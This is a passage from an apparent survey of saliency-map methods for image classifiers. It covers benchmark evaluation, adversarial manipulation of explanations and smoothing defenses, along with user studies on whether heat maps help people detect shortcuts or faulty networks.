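They applied ten methods, five related to CAM and five others, including integrated gradients and LIME. They mainly wanted to find out which measures that need no known answer agree best with this score. Average Drop, a common measure of how much confidence the network loses when it is given only the highlighted regions, agreed least. ARCC, the measure they propose, agreed most. It combines the ROAD removal test with a reward for compact maps and another for maps that stay the same when recomputed on the highlighted regions alone.

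The result for Average Drop fits another of their experiments. A map that highlights the whole image gets a perfect score because the model's confidence does not drop. ARCC's success, however, may come partly from the dataset, because the planted shapes are small and ARCC rewards compact maps. On FunnyBirds, where the important parts are spread over the bird, ARCC did no better than ROAD alone.

Domeniconi and colleagues assume that a network with 99% accuracy uses the whole shape. The background carries no information about the class by design, but the network may need only part of the shape. It could tell triangles from squares by their corners. If a network used a quarter of a shape's pixels and the map marked exactly those, the cosine similarity would be only 0.5, while a less faithful map that filled in the whole shape would score 1.

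### From artificial images to photographs

Results on artificial images often disagree across benchmarks, which makes a good score on any one of them less useful. Integrated gradients had the best average among the general methods on FunnyBirds but failed in AttributionLab when used with its usual black baseline. Grad-CAM passed the AttributionLab test for supporting pixels but missed many relevant parts of the birds. Some of this disagreement is expected, because the benchmarks test different things and their important regions differ in size.

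Results on FunnyBirds also depended on the network. The general methods did consistently better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and some of them, including RISE and gradient times input, changed rank. Since the ranking can change between two networks trained on the same cartoon birds, there is little reason to expect it to hold for a different network trained on photographs.

Hesse and colleagues are more optimistic. When they tried real backgrounds and textured parts, their results hardly changed, because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They also point out that several of their findings agree with earlier work. This suggests that the results don't depend on the birds' plain look. But photographs differ from cartoon birds in more than texture. In a photograph, the background often helps predict the class, the evidence rarely divides into five separate parts, and no one can redraw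 the scene with one part removed.

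## Changing the map or the prediction on purpose

Benchmarks with known answers use unaltered images, so they don't test whether someone can deliberately change the map. To test this, experimenters search for a small change to the image or the network's weights that moves the highlighted region but barely changes the prediction. A developer could use such a change to hide a network's reliance on a hospital's marker by making the map highlight the lung instead.

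### Small changes to the image

Adversarial examples change a network's label with noise that people can't see. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, use the same kind of search to change the map and keep the label. If $I(x)$ is the map of image $x$ and $\delta$ is the change to the image, they look for

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every pixel and the same label}$$

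where $D$ measures how much the map has changed. One version lowers the attributions of the highest-ranked pixels, another moves the map's centre of mass, and a third concentrates the map in a chosen region.

"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested the absolute gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network, SqueezeNet, had classified correctly. Changing pixels by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 moved the highlights substantially but barely affected the network's confidence. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the highlight moved to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate.

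Random noise of this size damaged the map far less than the deliberate search did, but it still left less than 30% overlap between the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after. Those pixels make up only about 2% of the image, so two unrelated maps would overlap by about 2%. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise mostly preserved the map's overall shape.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a harder goal. They choose a target map $h^t$ in advance and adjust the image until its own map $h$ matches the target, while all the network's outputs $g$ stay nearly constant. The search minimizes

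$$\lVert h(x+\delta)-h^t\rVert^2+\gamma\,\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the second goal. They could give a photograph of a dog the map of a cat, and in another case the map displayed a line of text announcing the manipulation.

This worked on VGG-16 for all six methods tested: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution, which multiplies the weights by patterns learned from data. Across 100 images per method, no predicted label changed, and the vector of class probabilities typically moved by only about 0.001. AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave comparable results.

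A map can be insensitive to the network's weights and still be very sensitive to the input image. Guided backpropagation's map barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights, but a change to the image too small to see could make it highlight different pixels.

Each manipulated image required hundreds of search steps and access to the network's weights, so an ordinary photograph is unlikely to contain such a pattern by accident. The experiments matter most when someone has a motive to mislead, or when a reader assumes that similar images have similar maps.

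### Why the map turns so quickly

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect with geometry. Images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. If the surface is sharply curved, a short step along it turns the gradient by a large angle while the score stays the same. For example, a step of length 1 along a circle turns the perpendicular by about half a degree if the radius is 100, but by about 115 degrees if the radius is 0.5.

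In a ReLU network these surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges. The score max(x1, x2) shows what happens at an edge:

| Input | Score | Gradient | Integrated gradients, black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5.01, 5) | 5.01 | (1, 0) | (5.01, 0) |
| (5, 5.01) | 5.01 | (0, 1) | (0, 5.01) |

Each pixel's value changes by only 0.01 and the score stays the same, but all of the attribution moves from one pixel to the other.

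To limit the curvature, one can replace ReLU with the softplus function, which rounds off its corner:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

A large β makes softplus almost identical to ReLU, and a small β makes the bend gentler. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for such a network, as long as the gradient doesn't come too close to zero,

$$\lVert n(p)-n(p_0)\rVert\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,p_0)\le\beta C\,d(p,p_0)$$

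Here $n$ is the gradient scaled to length one, $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby images with the same score, $d$ is the distance between them along the surface, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the area, and $C$ depends on the weights. The distance along a folded surface can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so the gradient's direction can change greatly even between images that look identical. The theorem gives only an upper limit and covers only the gradient. The evidence that the other methods behave similarly is experimental.

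Ghorbani and colleagues add that images have so many pixels that tiny changes add up. For a single unit with output $q(w\cdot x)$, where $q$ is a smooth function, a small change $\delta$ alters every entry of the gradient by the relative amount

$$\frac{q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)}\;w\cdot\delta$$

If every pixel changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, $w\cdot\delta$ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For a weight vector of length one with entries of equal magnitude, that sum is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224-by-224 colour photograph. This fits the finding that CIFAR-10 maps were harder to manipulate. But the formula gives the same relative change for every pixel, so a single unit can only make the whole map stronger or weaker. Moving the highlight requires several units that respond differently.

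### Smoothing and what it costs

The bound gives a reason to compute the map on a copy of the network that uses softplus with a small β, around 1, while leaving the classifier unchanged. When Dombrowski and colleagues lowered β, the maps of their manipulated images became similar to the original maps again. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but the maps these attacks produced were much further from the target.

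In the example above, max(x1, x2) equals x2 + ReLU(x1 - x2). Replacing ReLU with softplus (β = 1) gives a gradient of (0.5025, 0.4975) at (5.01, 5), and swapping the two inputs only swaps these nearly equal numbers.

SmoothGrad has a similar effect. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a single ReLU unit, averaging the gradient over a suitable kind of noise gives exactly the gradient of a softplus unit. In deeper networks, the two methods' maps only look similar. Softplus needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the input, and typically uses 10 to 50 copies.

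The larger problem is that the map now describes a different function. At (7, 5), the original gradient is (1, 0), because a small change to x2 has no effect, while the smoothed gradient is (0.88, 0.12). In the experiments, the gradient maps also became less like those of the original network as β fell, and came to resemble the maps of LRP and guided backpropagation. DenseNet-121 needed a larger β than the other networks in the search for manipulated images, because at lower values its softplus map no longer resembled its ReLU map.

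A smoothed map can still be the better choice for someone who wants to know how the score behaves across a neighbourhood of similar images. But it shows less accurately how the network responds at this exact image, and its stability is not evidence that it is faithful.

### Altering the weights

Manipulating an image affects one map. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, altered the network so that its maps became misleading on images it had never seen. They continued the training of VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121 with the objective

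$$\text{classification loss}+\lambda\cdot\text{map penalty}$$

The penalty is lower when the model produces the desired kind of map. One version makes the map highlight the border of the picture, whatever the picture shows. Other versions suppress the pixels that originally ranked highest, move the map's centre of mass, or swap the maps for two classes.

On 10,000 validation images, these are the shares of Grad-CAM maps that changed enough to count as fooled, by thresholds that Heo and colleagues set themselves:

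| Change to the Grad-CAM map | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight the border | 89.2% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Suppress the top pixels | 96.0% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Move the centre of mass | 81.0% | 67.3% | 72.7% |

LRP was also vulnerable, though the border version worked on only 26.6% of its maps on DenseNet121. Exchanging the maps for "African elephant" and "fire truck" was harder. It succeeded for about 95% of the LRP maps on VGG19, but for at most 4% on DenseNet121 with either method. Across all versions, the accuracy of the top guess fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, so a buyer who checked only the accuracy might not notice the manipulation.

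Someone can change a network's gradients to deceive without changing its predictions on ordinary images, because these images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) treats them as a surface in that space. It uses a theorem from differential geometry to show that a function's values on the surface fix its derivatives along the surface, but its derivatives at right angles to the surface can be anything. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every real image. Then the scores x1 + x2, 2·x1 and 5·x1 - 3·x2 agree on all real images, but their gradients are (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, -3). Adding the same function to all class scores, as Srinivas and Fleuret did, also changes gradients without changing predictions.

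All three of these gradients are correct sensitivities, since the three functions would respond differently to images with unequal pixels. The maps from Heo and colleagues' altered network could likewise be faithful if the alteration changed what the network uses. Heo and colleagues tested this on DenseNet121 by removing pixels. When they removed pixels in the order of the original Grad-CAM map, the outputs of the original and altered networks fell almost identically. Removing pixels in the order of the new map reduced both networks' outputs less than removing them in random order.

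The comparison with a random order has the usual problem that scattered holes can do more damage than compact ones. The near-identical curves are better evidence because both networks received the same damaged images. These curves suggest that the altered network still depended on the original regions and that its new map was unfaithful. Grad-CAM had passed the weight-randomization test, so passing that test does not protect a method against this kind of manipulation.

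Comparing several methods may expose some manipulations. Altering VGG19 to move its Grad-CAM maps to the border fooled only 5.8% of its LRP maps. SmoothGrad was also harder to fool. Heo and colleagues could make SmoothGrad maps look convincingly wrong on VGG19 only by lowering the model's top-five accuracy by about 10 points.

### Shifting every image

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* changes the map without changing what the network computes for any picture. The test adds the same values $m$ to every image and adjusts the biases in the first layer to cancel them. For one linear unit with output $w\cdot x+b$, the new bias is $b-w\cdot m$, and the output is

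$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

The gradient is $w$ in both cases. But gradient times input changes from $w_ix_i$ to $w_ix_i+w_im_i$, so the shift itself appears in the map.

In the three-pixel network, subtracting 1 from every pixel changes the input from (2, 1, 1) to (1, 0, 0), and biases of 1, 2 and 0 restore the hidden units to their original values. The score is still 3 and the gradient is still (3, 1, -4), but gradient times input changes from (6, 1, -4) to (3, 0, 0). The paper did the same with MNIST, shifting the pixel range from [0, 1] to [-1, 0]. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed the same, but the maps for gradient times input, basic LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline changed.

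The obvious reply is that the baseline should shift along with the images. Integrated gradients depends on the difference between the image and the baseline $x'$, and

$$(x+m)-(x'+m)=x-x'$$

With the baseline (-1, -1, -1), the shifted network gives (6, 1, -4) again. In the MNIST test, integrated gradients passed when its baseline was the lowest pixel value in the data, because that value shifted with the images.

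The paper answers with shifts that differ from pixel to pixel. After it added a checkerboard to every image, a uniformly black baseline no longer matched what black had become, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. It also worked backwards from a desired map $\hat s$, dividing it by the gradient to find the necessary shift:

$$m_i=\frac{\hat s_i}{\partial f/\partial x_i}-x_i$$

With this shift, limited so that the digit stayed visible, the map for an MNIST digit showed a hand-drawn cat.

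The reply still holds in principle, since adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would cancel its effect. But the user has to know the image encoding to do this, and gradient times input has no baseline to adjust. The test therefore mostly exposes the assumption that zero means "nothing". That assumption can fail without bad intent, because subtracting the average colour before training also shifts the input in this way.

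### When the label changes and the map does not

Ordinary adversarial images instead change the prediction, which raises the question of whether the map should change too. *CNN Fixations* shows two photographs altered with DeepFool, a program that searches for a small change to an image that will alter a network's label. VGG-16 gave both photographs a new label, but the backtracking map stayed on the original object, while the maps from gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM were affected. Mopuri and colleagues call their method robust for this reason. They give no measurements beyond the two examples.

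The stability is useful for finding objects. The object is still in the picture, and a program that crops it or draws a box around it shouldn't lose it because of invisible noise.

The map is more doubtful as an explanation of the new label. The trace starts at the unit for the wrong class, so its fixations should mark the evidence for that class. That evidence may lie on the object if the noise has altered the object's features so that they now support the wrong class. But the map would look the same if the trace followed the strongest activations regardless of class, as the maps from an untrained VGG-16 suggested it might.

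Restoring the original pixels would help distinguish between these interpretations. If restoring only the highlighted region brought back the old label, and restoring an equally large region elsewhere did not, the map would have correctly highlighted where the noise changed the label.

Even a faithful map of the wrong class's score may not show why the label changed. The object may supply most of the activation both before and after the attack, while the noise accounts for the entire difference. Explaining the change would require comparing the two images.

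### Fault in the method or fault in the network

No attack could change the map produced by a method that always highlighted the centre of the image. Stability is therefore desirable only if what the map describes has stayed the same.

A gradient map that changes when the image is altered is often still correct. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a saliency map measures sensitivity at one exact input, and that it can be correct at both the original and the altered image. The instability then comes from the network. In the example of max(x1, x2), the larger pixel is the only one where a small change affects the output, and the alteration has changed which pixel is larger.

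The jump in integrated gradients from (5.01, 0) to (0, 5.01) is harder to defend as a measure of contribution. Averaging over the orders in which the pixels could change gives (2.51, 2.5) before and (2.5, 2.51) after. Both methods satisfy completeness and explain the same function with the same baseline, so the instability here comes from the choice of path. In a deep network, the average over orders could also be unstable, because the outputs for images with some pixels removed might change too.

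The input shift leaves the network's response to every picture unchanged, so the error comes from the method's fixed zero. For the altered DenseNet121, the pixel-removal curves suggest that the network still worked much as before and that Grad-CAM misdescribed it.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

If the network is the unstable part, one can train a steadier one. Adversarial training, which made the gradients highlight only the digit in BlockMNIST, often produces gradients concentrated on few pixels. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, offer a mathematical reason. If each pixel can change by up to ε, the score of a linear classifier can change by up to

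$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

In the small network, with the gradient (3, 1, -4), this is 8ε. Training against such changes effectively penalizes the sum of the absolute gradients, which tends to push many entries to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of unlimited data, unlimited hidden units and vanishing ε. Their objective matches adversarial training exactly only for certain loss functions. The proof explains why the maps are sparse, but a sparse map doesn't necessarily show more accurately what each pixel contributed.

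Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that robust training also has a drawback for the maps. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a layer that blurs the feature maps. These are their results for the gradient on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet:

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blur |
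|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: output stability (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette: sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| ImageNette: output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and steadier under random noise in the image. But output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores, got worse. This may be partly an effect of the measure, because a robust network's scores change less, so the same change in the map gives a worse value. The blur reversed some of this decline, but ordinary training still gave the best output stability on all three datasets, for both the gradient and integrated gradients.

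*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) connects curvature with respect to the weights to curvature with respect to the image. It argues that settling in flatter regions of weight space during training makes gradient maps harder to manipulate.

These approaches all replace the network, so they help someone who can still choose how to train it but can't stabilize the explanation of a classifier already in use. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy and offers little protection against manipulation by the classifier's owner. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned an adversarially trained ResNet50 until Grad-CAM highlighted the border of the image, and the network kept its accuracy and its resistance to altered images.

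## What people can do with the maps

Heo and colleagues showed that a network's owner can make its saliency maps misleading. But most people who look at these maps are using an ordinary network and have a practical question, such as whether a label is right or whether the network will work at another hospital. Maps have helped answer such questions in a few well-known cases, but people in controlled studies have gained much less from them.

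### The tag on the horse pictures

The best-known success comes from *Analyzing Classifiers*, which compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that condenses many small patches of an image into statistics and passes them to a linear classifier. Both had learned to recognize the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC. The network had a higher mean average precision, 72.1% against 60.0%, but the two scored almost the same on the "horse" class, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

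In the LRP maps for a horse photograph, the network's relevance lay on the horse, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the dataset's horse pictures had such a tag. Nobody had noticed the tags, although the dataset had been a standard benchmark for almost a decade.

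Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse".

These edits make the case convincing. The map alone could have been wrong, because LRP might have put the relevance in the wrong place, and its rule for this classifier spreads relevance evenly over whole patches. The edits don't depend on LRP, and they avoid the usual problem with removing pixels, because about four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so a horse without one was not unusual. Damage to an image can easily lower a score, but it is unlikely to make the classifier label a car as a horse in particular.

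Researchers call such reliance on an unintended cue "Clever Hans" behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) tells the story of Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions. That explanation was also based on an intervention, since Hans could no longer answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face.

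The convolutional network did not use the tag, but it relied on a different shortcut. Its input images had to be square, so a program padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a program that computes maps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones into clusters, so that a person needs to look at only a few examples from each. Nobody had noticed it by looking at the maps, although the team had inspected maps for all 20 classes. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four clusters: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags in upright pictures, and tags in wide ones. The classifier could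 therefore also recognize horse pictures without using a tag, as it must have done for the many pictures that had none.

### Finding a faulty network

The people who found the tag were experts on LRP, and they had a second model for comparison. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether other people could use maps to recognize a faulty network. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the network's predicted breeds, and maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

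For a normal network, the median ratings were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a network that relied on the background, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants said that the second network's maps did not highlight what they expected, so the maps gave them useful information. But the ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the network.

Participants rejected other faulty networks more firmly, including one trained on partly wrong labels (medians of 1, 2 and 1) and one with a randomized top layer. For these networks, they mostly relied on the predicted breeds, which were visibly wrong, and seldom mentioned the maps. As the study acknowledges, this may be because people can often judge a dog's breed for themselves. Every participant saw maps of some kind, so the ratings can't show how people would have done without them.

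A second study added that comparison. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one group that the network might rely on a shortcut and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and a control group saw only the predictions. Others saw TCAV scores, which measure how much a class depends on a concept that the user has defined, such as stripes. These are the median ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 5:

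| Participants saw | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People with SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty network one point lower than people without maps did. The maps therefore seem to have made people more skeptical, as they should have been, though the difference was statistically significant only in the group without a warning. The typical participant with maps still gave a 3, the middle of the scale, and so was unsure about the network but did not reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected it.

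To make sure that a network really was faulty, the 2022 study used a systematic version of the sports-car test. If $\hat y(x)$ is the network's label for image $x$ and $j$ is the class that goes with the shortcut, then

$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(\hat y(x\text{ with the signal added})=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\neq j\big)$$

To compute the score, one adds the suspicious signal to images that the network assigns to other classes and counts how often the label changes to $j$. A network counted as faulty if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

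This check matters because, in the study's tests without participants, maps often highlighted a planted tag even when the network did not rely on it. They also largely failed to reveal a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can confirm a network's reliance on a visible signal if someone already suspects it. The signal has to be present in the image, and the map has to explain the class that goes with it.

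*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, and proposes a way to score explanation methods on this ability. Even if it is right, people may not notice the information in a map, as the padding on the aeroplane pictures shows.

### Judging a single prediction

A more everyday use of a map is to decide whether to accept one particular label. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 people recruited online. Each saw a photograph, the label from a ResNet-34 and the network's confidence, and then answered whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Others also saw one of the following:

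- a Grad-CAM map;
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that maximize the network's confidence;
- a map from a program that finds the most conspicuous object and ignores the classifier;
- the three most similar training images of the predicted class.

The table gives the average accuracy of each group's answers on general ImageNet photographs and on photographs of dogs, where the task was to tell 120 breeds apart:

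| Additional information | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made almost no difference, and the training images helped most. On dogs, extremal perturbation and the training images made people significantly less accurate. The test was deliberately hard: one third of the images were correctly labelled photographs, one third were misclassified photographs and one third were adversarial images. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group scored on dogs.

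The maps look more useful on ordinary photographs. Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the full dataset. On ImageNet, accepting every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and its confidence reached 84.8%, and people who also had a heat map reached about 87 to 89%.

However, this range includes the maps made without using the classifier. People can apparently benefit from a heat map that contains no information about the network, perhaps because it directs them to the main object or makes them more sceptical (those who saw the conspicuous-object maps rejected labels more often than the others). The gain therefore isn't good evidence that people learned anything about the network's decision from Grad-CAM.

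On ordinary dog photographs, people with heat maps were less accurate than a simple threshold on the network's own confidence, which was right 81.1% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that most participants knew too little about dog breeds to correct the network. Highlighting a dog's body doesn't help much if the viewer can't tell which feature separates two breeds. On adversarial dog pictures, explanations tended to make people accept the wrong label.

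The study also found that the usual localization scores hardly predict which maps help people. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between people's accuracy and either the pointing game score or the overlap with a bounding box was at most 0.22. In the other comparisons it was close to zero.

Expertise in machine learning did not obviously help. Five researchers with Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for six researchers with training images. The groups are too small to estimate the difference precisely.

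Nguyen and colleagues showed people the predicted label, so participants could compare it with the photograph and ignore the map. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) hid the labels in *HIVE* to prevent this. Their study had nearly 1,000 participants and tested explanations from four methods: Grad-CAM, a network with built-in heat maps, and two networks that match parts of the image to patches from training images.

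In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw explanations for four possible predictions and picked the correct one 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These are the main figures from a study of several kinds of explanation, so they may not hold for Grad-CAM in particular.

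*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE gets unreliable answers because it asks people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. The objection concerns networks that use patches, but it could also apply to the 60% figure. It is weaker against the 40% figure, because that comes from a choice with one right answer.

HIVE's participants said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9% more accurate. People may therefore prefer a model with maps even when the maps barely help them catch its mistakes.

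Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, judged maps by whether they help people predict what a network will do. Participants studied examples of a network's predictions together with their maps, then predicted its output for new images without maps. This tests whether people have learned something general about the network. The study had 1,150 participants, and the benefit of maps varied widely across its three scenarios. Maps helped people predict the output of a biased network that distinguished huskies from wolves, but they did not help with easily confused ImageNet classes.

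This fits the horse case. A few maps can reveal that a network relies on one visible cue separate from the object, but they are less helpful when it distinguishes two kinds of fox by subtle features of the animal, because every map highlights the fox.

### Chest X-rays

In medicine, a map may have to show a doctor where the disease is. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They checked whether the maps matched the areas marked as diseased, changed when the weights were randomized, and stayed similar when the network was retrained or replaced by one with a different design. Every method failed at least one test. The maps also located disease less accurately than networks trained specifically to locate it.

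*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven methods did worse than a separate group of radiologists who marked the same images. The gap was larger for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes.

A map that misses the outline may still be faithful to the network, but that doesn't help a doctor who wants to find the disease.

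Maps can be more useful to someone checking the network. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 very accurately. The training images of patients with the disease came from different sources than those of patients without it, so anything that distinguished the sources could also predict the diagnosis. The maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that mark a patient's left or right side.

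As in the horse case, DeGrave and colleagues followed up the maps with other tests. They tried the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, where performance fell sharply. They also trained a second kind of network to turn negative images into positive ones and vice versa, and it changed the text markers along with the lungs. Neither test depends on a saliency method, so the results are good evidence that the networks relied on shortcuts.

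*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) studied whether heat maps protect doctors from a faulty network. 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. On their own, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even when the maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, most clinicians did not use them to discount the bad advice.

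### Where, but not what

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that a saliency map leaves out the explanation, because it shows which part of the image mattered but not what the network did with that part. Its example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps, one for the correct breed and one for "transverse flute". Both highlight much the same area of the dog's face, so someone who saw only the first might be reassured by a map that would support an absurd label equally well.

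The example combines two problems. One is poor class sensitivity, which a better method might fix. The other is that networks can combine pixels differently and still get the same map, and this would remain a problem even if the map were perfectly faithful. Suppose one network computes the score x1 + x2, another computes x1·x2, and both pixels have the value 2. Both scores are 4. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives both networks the same map, (2, 2). But the first network adds up separate pieces of evidence, while the second requires both pixels at once. If x1 drops to 0, the first score falls to 2 and the second to 0.

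People often guess at what a map doesn't show. On "sheep", the convolutional network in *Analyzing Classifiers* had an average precision of 74.0%, against 49.6% for the Fisher vector classifier. The network's map highlighted the outline of the sheep, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the wool. *Analyzing Classifiers* concludes that the network was better mainly because it could model the animal's exact shape. The map shows only that relevance lay along the outline, though the explanation may well be true. One could test it by changing the shape and keeping the wool, or the reverse.

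Rudin recommends using models designed so that people can follow their reasoning, at least when the stakes are high. HIVE suggests that this isn't a complete solution, because three of the four methods it tested were built to be interpretable and people still struggled to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Rudin's recommendation also doesn't help someone who has to check a network already in use.

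Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of this criticism and treat a map as a source of hypotheses. On this view, it doesn't matter much that the map of the horse picture couldn't establish what the classifier had learned. People looked at the corner it highlighted and saw the tag, and editing the images then showed that the classifier relied on it. Location was enough because the corner contained nothing else of interest. The criticism is stronger when the map highlights the object itself, since a dog's face contains shapes, textures and colours that might each have determined the label.

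This defence supports using the maps to find faults, but not to rule them out. A false alarm wastes only the time it takes to edit some images and run the network again. A missed fault is more serious, because nobody thinks to test for it. Experts who looked through the maps missed the padding on the aeroplane pictures, and a blurred background may not show up in a map. A map that highlights the right object is therefore weak grounds for trusting a network, although people probably use maps this way more than any other.
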